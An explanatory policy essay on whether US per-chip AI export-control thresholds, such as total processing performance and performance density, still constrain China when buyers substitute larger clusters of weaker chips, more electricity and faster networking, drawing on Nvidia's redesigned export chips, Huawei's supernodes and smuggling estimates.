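# Do Limits on Individual AI Chips Hold When Power and Networking Replace Efficiency?

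## What the thresholds measure and what they leave out

Export controls on AI chips require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain processors to certain countries. The United States introduced the best-known set, aimed at China, in October 2022 and has rewritten it several times since. The rules limit access to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They mostly do this through per-chip thresholds, which are legal limits on the specifications of a single processor. An exporter checks a processor against the same thresholds whether the order is for eight chips or eighty thousand.

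A buyer who cannot get the best chips can instead buy a larger number of weaker ones, link them together and pay a bigger electricity bill. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, builds AI computers this way. Whether the American thresholds still work against this approach depends largely on what they measure.

### Why governments regulate the chip

AI models need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and compute is probably the easiest of these to regulate. Algorithms can be sent by email, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and inspectors can count them. The supply also depends on few firms. The typical AI chip is a GPU (graphics processing unit), and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU sales at over 90 per cent. Nvidia designs its chips and has them made by a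 foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. A regulator that can control a handful of designers and foundries can therefore control most of the supply.

The stated reason for using that hold is military. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, first justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. When it revised the rule a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put more weight on frontier AI models and their possible uses in target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published this November, also lists cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation.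 Earlier export policy had tried to keep the United States a step or two ahead. According to *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the new aim was "as large of a lead as possible".

Exporters asked Kendler, who ran export administration at the time, which definition of artificial intelligence the rule relied on. She answered that it relied on none and that the controls are based on the chip's technical parameters. That makes the rule easy to apply, but the policy works only to the extent that a few figures on a chip's data sheet reflect what the government cares about, which is how much AI a buyer can train and run.

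### How a chip, its memory and its links work together

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does this with many small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call that step a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. Nvidia's Tensor Cores are specialised units that process whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the first generation as multiplying two four-by-four tables of 16-bit numbers and adding a third, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates. A number's bit length is how much storage it takes up. Shorter numbers are less precise but easier to process, and a chip's speed usually doubles when it goes from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

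A large model does not fit inside the processor, so its numbers are stored in separate memory and must reach the arithmetic units before they can be used. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that the manufacturer packages beside the AI chip, with a very wide connection between the two, and it determines how fast data can reach the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across Nvidia's data-centre line from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A processor with a very high rated speed can therefore spend much of its time waiting for data. The problem is worst when a trained model generates text, because each new word requires reading a great many stored values again and doing little arithmetic on each.

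Training a large model takes many chips, so the links between them matter as well. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, uses very fast links to make a group of chips work almost as one machine. A scale-out network uses slower links to join many such groups into a cluster. During training, each chip works through its share of the problem and then exchanges results with the others, thousands of times over. If the exchange is slow, expensive processors sit idle until it finishes. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a real workload achieves, depends on the memory, the links, the software and the size of the cluster as much as on the processor.

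### The two formulas

The main measure in the American rules is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The factor of two counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers. Multiplying by bit length prevents a maker from making a chip look slower or faster by choosing a convenient precision, since TPP stays the same when halving the bit length doubles the speed. If TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts. The speed must be the one for dense calculations, not the doubled rate that makers can advertise for some chips that skip zeros.

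Performance density is the second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ (die area in square millimetres)

The die is the piece of silicon itself. According to an analysis of the October 2023 rule by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the die area includes all logic dies that a foundry made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in processes of roughly 16 nanometres and below. It includes on-chip caches but not the separate HBM stacks.

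Three Nvidia chips illustrate the formulas: the A100 from 2020, the H100 from 2022, and the H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed mainly for export. The speeds and areas below are published specifications.

| Chip | Peak dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 |
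| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The H100 and the H20 have dies of the same size, so their densities differ only because of speed. One H100 has the TPP of about 6.7 H20s.

Because TPP uses the highest product of speed and bit length, it can overstate the performance developers get from the most powerful chips. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its legal TPP is 56,000, based on the 4-bit figure, but a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers gets the equivalent of 36,000.

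### How the thresholds moved

Under the original rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two tests. It had to score at least 4,800 on the measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security later renamed TPP. Bureau staff gave the example of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The chip also had to be able to transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second, in and out combined, excluding traffic to its memory. The A100 barely met both tests. Kendler said the second test picked out chips that can send information to other chips very rapidly, which a buyer building a cluster needs. Requiring both tests in effect exempted fast chips with slow connections to other chips, such as gaming cards.

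A chip was restricted only if it met both tests, so a designer could avoid the limits by failing one of them. Nvidia reduced the interconnect bandwidth of the A100 and H100, left their arithmetic performance largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. By the following autumn, the Bureau had concluded that chips outside its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

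In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its link speed, so the rule covered the A800 and H800. The Bureau also wanted to control slower chips, because a buyer could acquire them in large numbers. Lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards, which CSET suggested was why the Bureau used performance density instead. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a full licence if its density is at least 5.92. Below the full-licence thresholds, exporters to China must give the Bureau 25 days' notice for chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

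The Bureau said the density test was meant to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would match the restricted ones when combined, so the drafters had anticipated at least this form of substitution in 2023. If Nvidia cut the H100 into five equal pieces and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of about 3,160, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. If Nvidia cut it into ten, each piece would have a TPP of about 1,580, and the density test does not apply below 1,600.

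The H20 goes through another gap. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the notification tier's 2,400 line, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would catch it at a lower TPP. To sell a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 without notice, a maker would have to get its density under 1.6, which means spreading the circuits over about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than three and a half times the area of an H100 die. The density test thus makes it expensive to use a modern process for a chip that stays under the TPP limit. It is much less effective against a large chip made on an older process, because a chip passes more easily the less performance it gets from each square millimetre. CSET described density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, and noted that denser chips usually use less energy for the same work. Among chips under 4,800, then, the rule tends to allow the less efficient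 ones, which are the chips a buyer would combine with more power and networking to make up for lower efficiency.

In December 2024 the controls were extended to memory. Under the new test, an HBM stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area. Del Sozzo and colleagues read this as restricting HBM2e and everything newer, while leaving HBM2, an eight-year-old industry standard, generally free to export. The test does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because the TPP and density tests cover the finished product. It restricts the separate stacks that a Chinese chipmaker would buy to put beside its own processor, whereas the other tests restrict whole chips.

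In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which kept the TPP and density thresholds and would have extended licensing worldwide. The rule never took effect. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the Bureau removed it from the regulations this November.

The most recent change loosened the per-chip limits. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case, instead of presuming denial, on exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The 4,800 TPP threshold still determines whether an exporter needs a licence, but exporters now have a realistic chance of getting one for chips below both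 new limits. Chips above either limit still face a presumption of denial, which keeps the newest generation out of China.

The conditions attached to the change address other concerns. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check the specifications of each shipment, though it may test only a sample. The softer policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip shipped from a third country is still subject to the presumption of denial.

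Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that when the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that could be exported, the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. Now that the H200 can be exported, the ratio is 3.54. The original 2022 rule would result in the same ratio today.

### Whom the thresholds bind

A threshold in an American regulation imposes a duty on someone who wants to move a chip, most plainly an exporter in the United States. The 2023 revision also covers sales to more than forty other countries, and sales anywhere to companies headquartered in China, because the Bureau had seen Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries.

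The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods that firms abroad make with American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced foundry depends on such equipment, so the rule covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan even if the chip has never entered the United States. A Chinese company that uses American software to design a chip above the threshold also needs a licence to send the design file to a foreign foundry.

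This is awkward to enforce on foundries because, as CSET pointed out, they had no technical means of reading TPP or density from a design file and relied on what the customer told them. In 2023 the Bureau gave them a cruder signal, requiring a foundry to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors that would go into a product with HBM. In January 2025 a due diligence rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) required foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips above the threshold unless they can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this November's rule narrows the ways of rebutting that presumption for designers without approved or authorised status, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

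When a Chinese foundry makes a chip for a Chinese customer, no export takes place and nobody is likely to apply to Washington for a licence, whatever the foreign direct product rule might imply about the American machines in the factory. The TPP formula does not prevent the foundry from making a chip rated at 5,000, or at 15,000. The obstacle is a separate set of controls on chipmaking equipment and assistance, which Kendler presented alongside the chip thresholds. They restrict sales of American tools and parts to Chinese plants that make logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and restrict Americans from helping those plants. Parallel limits apply to plants that make advanced memory.

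Any verdict on substitution should distinguish clusters built from imported chips from those built from Chinese-made ones. A Chinese firm that builds a cluster from imported H20s is working under the per-chip thresholds. If it uses Huawei processors from a Chinese foundry instead, the thresholds' only effect has been to deny it the better imported chip, and the binding limit is how many processors the foundry can make with the tools and memory it has.

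### What the formulas leave out

Neither formula has a term for electricity. The January 2026 rule requires an applicant to report a chip's power consumption at peak speed, its link bandwidth, and its memory size, but limits none of them. A buyer with cheap power can therefore accept an inefficient chip, and the inefficiency doesn't affect the chip's legal status.

The thresholds also leave out the number of chips, except within a single package or circuit board. Anyone who puts several small dies in one package, or several packages on one board, must add up their TPP, so a maker cannot avoid the limits by combining weaker chips in this way. TPP is not added across boards. The 2023 text on computers covers any machine "containing integrated circuits, any of which meets or exceeds" the full-licence limit for a single chip, so it does not cover a cabinet holding hundreds of chips just under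 that limit. The basic test of whether a chip needs a licence does not consider quantity, although there is a separate control on supercomputers and two rules from 2026 do set total limits. One caps shipments of each approved product to China, and the other caps the total TPP that a data centre may supply remotely to Chinese companies.

The 2022 test included the bandwidth of a chip's links to other chips. This was dropped in 2023, with good reason, because chipmakers could get round the rule by keeping bandwidth below the threshold. As a result, a chip with low processing power may now have links as fast as its maker can build. Nvidia's specifications give the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink as the H100, and slightly faster memory. The H20's TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's, but this understates how useful it is for jobs limited by memory or networking. The memory ceiling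 of January 2026 partly fills this gap, but only for much more powerful chips.

TPP doesn't account for utilisation because it measures peak performance. The 2022 rule defined the processing rate as the highest theoretically possible with every processing element running at once, and accepted the best figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak figures throughout their study, but cautioned that real computing may not reach them. Regulators have a fair reason to use peak figures, since utilisation depends on the customer, the software and the cluster, and no exporter could certify it in advance. Peak figures are also easier to agree on, though even the simpler arithmetic of the 2022 rule drew complaints that there were several ways to do it.

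Putting the missing terms back gives two equations that describe what a buyer ends up with:

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

power drawn = peak compute ÷ energy efficiency

Peak compute is the number of chips times the peak speed of each, and energy efficiency is the number of operations delivered per unit of electricity. The power equation is approximate because a stalled chip draws somewhat less power than a busy one. It also leaves out cooling and networking equipment.

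A buyer who wants the equivalent of 1,000 H100s but can get only A100s needs about 3,200 chips at equal utilisation. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the A100 at 400, so the processors' maximum power draw rises from 0.7 megawatts to about 1.3. If the larger cluster's links are inadequate and utilisation drops from, say, 40 per cent to 30, the buyer needs about 4,200 chips and 1.7 megawatts to run them, although the TPP of each chip is still 4,992.

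## The case that scale defeats per-chip limits

Critics of per-chip thresholds argue that they cap the peak speed of each chip but not the number of chips. A buyer who can get only chips a third as fast can order three times as many. On this view, a threshold makes the buyer use more electricity and cables but doesn't limit total computing power. China, the main target of the American rules, has a great deal of electricity, and its company Huawei has built networks for three decades.

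### How AI work divides

In training, a developer feeds a model examples in large batches. Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide this work among chips. Each chip holds a copy of the model, processes its own slice of the batch, and calculates how each of the model's parameters should change. The chips then average these changes, and each applies the result to its copy. Apart from rounding, the average is what one chip would compute from the whole batch, so ten slow chips can produce the same model as one fast chip.

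If the model is too big for one chip's memory, engineers also split the model (called sharding), and each chip fetches the parts it lacks from other chips when it needs them. A trained model is even easier to spread across chips, because different users' requests are independent of each other.

### Huawei's version and Nvidia's

On 10 June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind American ones, so the company used "cluster computing to compensate for single chips". The quotation is from Schneider's *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (2025), an annotated translation. Ren added that AI depends on ample electricity and advanced networks, and that China has both.

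On 18 September 2025, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said he expected chipmaking in mainland China to lag for a relatively long time and wanted to build computing power from the manufacturing processes Huawei could use. Without access to the most advanced processes, the company had concentrated on "making breakthroughs by combining chips" (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). Huawei had by then installed more than 300 of its 384-chip supernodes, the machines behind its CloudMatrix 384 cloud service. The same month, Xu boasted that foreign firms might build better individual chips but could not build a supernode like Huawei's (Sun, 2025).

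The numbers have since grown. Huawei said at its conference this September that customers had more than 1,000 of the 384-chip machines, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The company also said its newest architecture can make a million processors work as one computer. But the largest cluster in its press text, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), has 256,000 cards, and Huawei was still deploying and testing it.

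Huawei sells these machines, so it has a reason to persuade customers that clusters work. Xu said in the 2025 speech that the company's "monetization strategy for AI is focused on hardware". Schneider pointed to an opposite incentive in Washington, where officials might see less harm in easing controls on chipmaking inputs if Huawei and the Chinese government seem weak. Ren's interview served both purposes. He called his chips a generation behind, and later said that stacking and clustering gave results on a par with the state of the art.

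Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the boldest version of the argument. "AI is a parallel computing problem", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, and he asked why China could not "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together" when it had so much energy. American data centres are short of power, so Nvidia has to get as much work as possible out of each watt. Huang said that where power is abundant, performance per watt doesn't matter and older chips will do. When Patel objected that Huawei's Ascend 910C had a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, Huang replied that Chinese users "use twice as many". In late 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct* (Paoli, 2025) had reported his related view that China was ahead in energy and construction.

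Huang was arguing for permission to sell to China. If Chinese firms can get the computing power anyway, a ban costs Nvidia sales and gains the United States nothing. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* reported.

Huang and Patel also disagreed about what it would mean for the limits to fail. Huang said China already had enough compute to train the models that worry Washington, although he also put American computing power at 100 times that of anywhere else. So by his standard, the controls fail once China has enough compute, even if it is far behind. Patel denied that any amount is enough, because every additional chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. Limits that only reduce China's compute therefore look pointless on Huang's account and worthwhile on Patel's,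 even if both agree on the size of the reduction.

### Nvidia's redesigned chips

Nvidia's products for China are the critics' main historical evidence. Each time the government published a formula, the company found a part of the chip that the formula limited only loosely or did not mention. The specifications below are Nvidia's.

| Chip | What Nvidia changed | Limit it avoided | The government's reply |
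|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Cut the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | The 2022 link-speed test | Dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, leaving TPP to decide |
| H800 | Cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | The 2022 link-speed test | The same |
| H20 | Cut the H100's 16-bit speed from 989 to 148 trillion operations per second, kept its links and enlarged its memory | The 2023 TPP and density thresholds | Required a licence from April 2025, then relented |

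The A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. They were slower only when exchanging results with other chips, and programmers can hide part of that delay by overlapping the exchange with other work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

The H20 did the reverse. It has 96 gigabytes of memory against the usual 80 on an H100, and reads it at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. The number of H20s a buyer needs to replace H100s therefore depends on the job. Matching the peak arithmetic of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s, which draw up to 2.7 megawatts instead of 0.7. Matching their memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model is generating text, takes about 840. In April 2025 the government responded with a new licence requirement, which Nvidia told investors covered the H20 and any other chip that equalled its memory bandwidth,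 its link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

Officials had expected to keep revising the rules. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security described performance density as a way to "preempt future workarounds", and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised updates "at least annually". According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*, the bureau created the notification tier because a buyer with enough resources could still train large AI systems on the less powerful chips. Critics make nearly the same argument, but the bureau drew the opposite conclusion, that weaker chips needed monitoring too.

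### "Whack-a-Chip"

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) published the best-known academic statement of the case, *Whack-a-Chip*, in November 2024, when the H20 was on open sale. The three researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, examined Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese internet company Tencent had just released along with its training code. They searched the code for features that only some chips support, to find out which chips Tencent had used.

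The scripts call a communications library that works on Nvidia's chips but not AMD's. They use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since the A100 generation. They also switch on a feature that lets chips read each other's memory directly across a network, which Nvidia restricts to data-centre products. The finely tuned network settings suggest that Tencent was running its own machines, since cloud companies rarely let customers adjust them.

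The code could narrow the field to a few modern data-centre chips but could not distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100. To identify the chip as an H20, the researchers relied on Tencent's notes on the model. A company that owned restricted chips might prefer to name a legal one. But Tencent had named the restricted A100 in its notes on an image model that May, so it does not seem to have been reluctant to name restricted chips.

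Gupta and colleagues credited software with making the weaker H20 chip good enough. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each word and so needs less arithmetic. Tencent trained it with 16-bit numbers where it could, and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed library to split the model across chips. Because the H20 has a large memory, Tencent did not need the common workaround of processing a batch in several smaller pieces.

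The paper shows that a capable developer could train a competitive model on a chip the rules allowed, but it is weaker on the resources this took. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20's peak 16-bit speed is only 15 per cent of the H100's. Tencent must have made up most of that difference with extra chips or extra time, and the paper gives neither figure. Some of its other evidence concerns getting hold of restricted chips through stockpiling, smuggling and cloud rental, which would weaken the controls even if AI work could not be divided among chips.

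Gupta and colleagues concluded that export controls on semiconductors "appear to be leaky proxies" for control over AI. They expected Nvidia to keep designing chips just under each new limit and Chinese companies to keep training on them. Their example was the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Its TPP of about 5,285 put it over the 4,800 limit, and Nvidia had already replaced it in China with the 4090D. Instead of ever-wider controls, they wanted the government to identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and train its own models on constrained hardware to estimate what Chinese developers could do.

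Two years later that cycle has mostly stopped, because the US government loosened its rules. It halted H20 sales in April 2025 but let them resume that summer, and since January it has considered licences for the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Nvidia has much less reason to weaken a chip for China when it can apply to sell a stronger one. Substitution has also moved towards Huawei's processors, which Chinese foundries can make without an American licence.

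*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a broader version of the argument. It predicts that Chinese workarounds will be less efficient and less profitable than Western technology but "nearly as good", and good enough to win customers whose money pays for further research. It argues that controls on chipmaking equipment are more likely to work, because the machines are heavy, hard to install and made in small numbers, whereas chips are made by the million and are easy to hide.

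### Could a 12-nanometre design catch up?

This section has so far taken weaker chips as given and considered using more of them. *Defying Moore*, a study in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, examines how much weaker the chips have to be. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. The researchers chose 12 nanometres because, as they read the rules, the restrictions on China begin roughly there.

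They first estimated what better manufacturing contributes by itself. They sorted a model's running time into parts limited by memory bandwidth, by arithmetic and by delays, and divided each share by the speed-up that newer manufacturing would bring:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory gain + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + delay share ÷ delay gain)

In the estimate for language models, memory bandwidth accounts for 0.26 of running time, arithmetic for 0.64 and delays for 0.10. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic units into the same area and runs them about 2.2 times as fast, which makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster. Memory bandwidth does not improve, because memory is a separate product that a maker can attach to an old chip or a new one. If the gain on delays is the square root of 6.7, one of the cases tested, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044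 + 0.039), or about 2.9, compared with the usual expectation of 8 for three generations. From 7 nanometres to 3, the modelled speedup is only 1.45. That figure is more relevant for Huawei, since Chinese foundries already make 7-nanometre chips.

The researchers then designed a 12-nanometre chip, Galileo, and simulated it on standard AI benchmarks. Galileo leaves out circuits that neural networks rarely use and sends data between its units ahead of time, so they spend less time waiting. One version had about the same peak speed as the 7-nanometre A100 but trained models 2.2 times as fast on average, with six times the energy efficiency. Nearly all of the gain came from higher utilisation. A larger version had a lower peak speed than a 350-watt H100 card but trained models 1.1 times as fast on average. That card is slower than the H100 in the earlier table.

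Despite its average across the benchmarks, the larger Galileo lost to the H100 at training BERT, an early language model and the benchmark most like today's systems. The researchers attributed this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit numbers, which they said a 12-nanometre chip could also adopt. The larger Galileo also needs HBM2e, a type of memory that Washington has restricted as a separate product since December 2024.

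Nobody has built Galileo. The study covers training on a single machine, so it does not test the large networks that substitution relies on. The researchers also acknowledge that software is a serious hurdle for any new design. The study is good evidence that transistor size is a poor guide to what a chip can do, but much weaker evidence that a Chinese company could soon sell a chip like Galileo.

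### What has to be true

The argument holds only if China can get enough chips in time to matter. The four or ten times as many that Huang describes would have to come from Nvidia under licence, from smugglers, or from Chinese factories with the tools and memory to make them. Patel repeatedly raised this problem, citing estimates that China had a tenth of America's computing power, and Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions".

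The networks have to work at the larger size. Adding chips usually lowers utilisation, so the buyer gains useful computing power only while the number of chips rises faster than utilisation falls. For example, doubling a cluster adds nothing if it halves utilisation.

Finally, the extra power has to be available where the buyer can build, at a price the buyer will pay. Huang said that in China "energy's free". The argument can still hold at a higher price, as long as the extra electricity costs less than the computing power is worth to the company or government buying it.

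## The case that per-chip limits still bind

Defenders of per-chip thresholds mostly accept that developers can divide AI work among weaker chips. But they argue that a developer who does this must find and pay for three or ten times as many chips, and then still more as the best chips improve.

### From a limit on each chip to a limit on the total

If factories can supply a buyer with only 100,000 chips a year, a rule that cuts each chip's speed by two-thirds also cuts the buyer's total computing power by two-thirds, even though the rule sets no limit on that total.

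*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations soon after Washington announced H200 sales to China in December 2025, applies this argument to Huawei. McGuire expected Huawei's strategy of making up for quality with quantity to fail because the company could not make enough chips. Even on generous assumptions, he estimated its 2025 output at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in total computing power.

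The number of extra chips is already large. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that replacing one chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, takes about four of Huawei's Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* puts the ratio at about three for the Ascend 910C and between 4.5 and 5.1 for the newer 950 series. The newer chips do worse because, as McGuire noted from Huawei's plans, their TPP is lower than the 910C's.

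Specifications can also understate the number of chips needed. McGuire cited DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, although it has about 80 per cent of the H100's TPP. Based on TPP, five 910Cs would replace four H100s, but based on DeepSeek's finding, it would take nearly seven.

Replacing powerful chips with a larger number of weaker ones uses up scarce inputs. Matching the arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s takes 6,700 of Nvidia's export chip, the H20. Those H20s need 6,700 full-size dies from an advanced foundry and about eight times as much high-bandwidth memory as the H100s. A supplier short of dies or memory would have little reason to use them this way unless the customer could buy nothing better.

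This argument works only if something else limits the number of chips. The threshold did not stop Chinese companies from buying hundreds of thousands of H20s. Huawei does face a shortage, but McGuire attributes it largely to the controls on chipmaking equipment, so those controls are part of the reason per-chip limits bind.

### Delay and cost

The American government said in 2022 that it wanted as large a lead as possible. By that standard, the controls partly succeed if they force the buyer to spend more money or time on a workaround, even if the workaround eventually works.

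Del Sozzo and colleagues give figures for the limits' effects on chip performance and cost. In 2025, the rules limited Nvidia's exports to China to a performance level that its best chips had passed in 2020. Allowing the H200 raised the limit to a level they had passed in 2024. The B300 delivered 5.16 times as much total processing performance (TPP) per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. Using the B300's 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit peak lowers these ratios to about 3.3 and 1.7.

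Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers felt the shortage. Dylan Patel and two colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in 2024 that the controls had slowed China and left it with far fewer H100s than it wanted (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*). But they also thought China had enough imported and domestic chips to build the world's largest training cluster if it put them in one place. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that the company did more than its rivals to validate Chinese-made chips, and that this probably led to a failed training run that delayed its V4 model by months.

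A delay of months helps only if someone uses the time. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argued in *Part III*, a report on building verification hardware into AI chips, that developers with more compute can use it to prepare defences. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, so no limit keeps that level out of reach forever. The same algorithms help developers with more compute, who stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences before others catch up. On this account, a limit has to hold back only those close to the frontier, and has to keep moving with it.

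Almost any result can count as a success under the delay-and-cost defence, since every workaround adds some delay or expense. A fairer test is whether the buyer ends up with less computing power than it would have had without the limits. A state that subsidises its chip industry may pay three times the price and still build the cluster.

Del Sozzo and colleagues agreed that the controls make compute harder and more expensive to get in the short term, but they saw little evidence that the gap would last. They cited Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. They also warned that controls give the excluded country a strong incentive to develop its own technology. Relaxing the controls may not remove that incentive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found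 that H200 sales eased China's shortage in the short term without appearing to change its push for domestic chips.

### How the gap compounds

If the best chips keep improving and the buyer's chip does not, the number needed to match one frontier chip grows every year:

chips needed = starting gap × (1 + yearly growth)^years

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's best data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. They found that 16-bit speed rose 68.7 per cent a year, memory bandwidth 29.6 per cent and speed per watt 55.4 per cent.

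Suppose a rule holds a buyer to a chip with a third of the speed and memory bandwidth of today's best chip, and half its energy efficiency. If the frontier improves at its historical rate, the buyer's position changes like this:

| To match one frontier chip of the day | Today | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker chips needed, by 16-bit speed | 3 | 8.5 | 24 |
| Weaker chips needed, by memory bandwidth | 3 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
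| Electricity for the same peak speed, as a multiple | 2 | 4.8 | 12 |

Matching a cluster of 10,000 frontier chips takes 30,000 of the weaker chips today and about 243,000 in four years, not counting any loss of utilisation. The gap grows much more slowly for work that depends on memory bandwidth.

Frontier developers also buy more chips each year. According to McGuire, compute for the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If that continued for four years, with run lengths and utilisation unchanged, a developer with access to the newest chips would need about 38 times as many chips as today, while one limited to today's chips would need about 311 times as many. Faster chips therefore explain only part of the frontier's growth, and a country with an ample supply of weaker chips could still compete on the part that comes from buying more of them.

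McGuire forecast an even steeper divergence after comparing Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. He expected the gap between their best chips to grow from five times to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Nvidia's historical rate of improvement alone would not widen the gap that quickly. The forecast also requires Huawei to improve very little, which McGuire thought likely because its Chinese foundry was stuck at 7 nanometres.

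The reachable chip can change, however. At the historical growth rate, the frontier would need about three and a half years to regain the lead it lost overnight when Washington allowed the H200. Compounding is therefore a good argument for leaving a threshold alone, but it is less relevant to the thresholds governments have actually kept.

### What smuggling suggests

If weaker chips were good substitutes, buyers would have little reason to break the law for stronger ones. Aarne and Petrie used smuggling as evidence that technical thresholds can work. They wrote that the October 2023 rule seemed to have covered the relevant chips, "leading to legal circumvention being replaced by widespread illegal smuggling". Smuggling did grow, but it didn't fully replace legal circumvention, since Nvidia went on to sell the H20 legally.

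Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways. Epoch counted chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing on the way to buyers outside China, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI compute. The 90 per cent range was 290,000 to 1.6 million.

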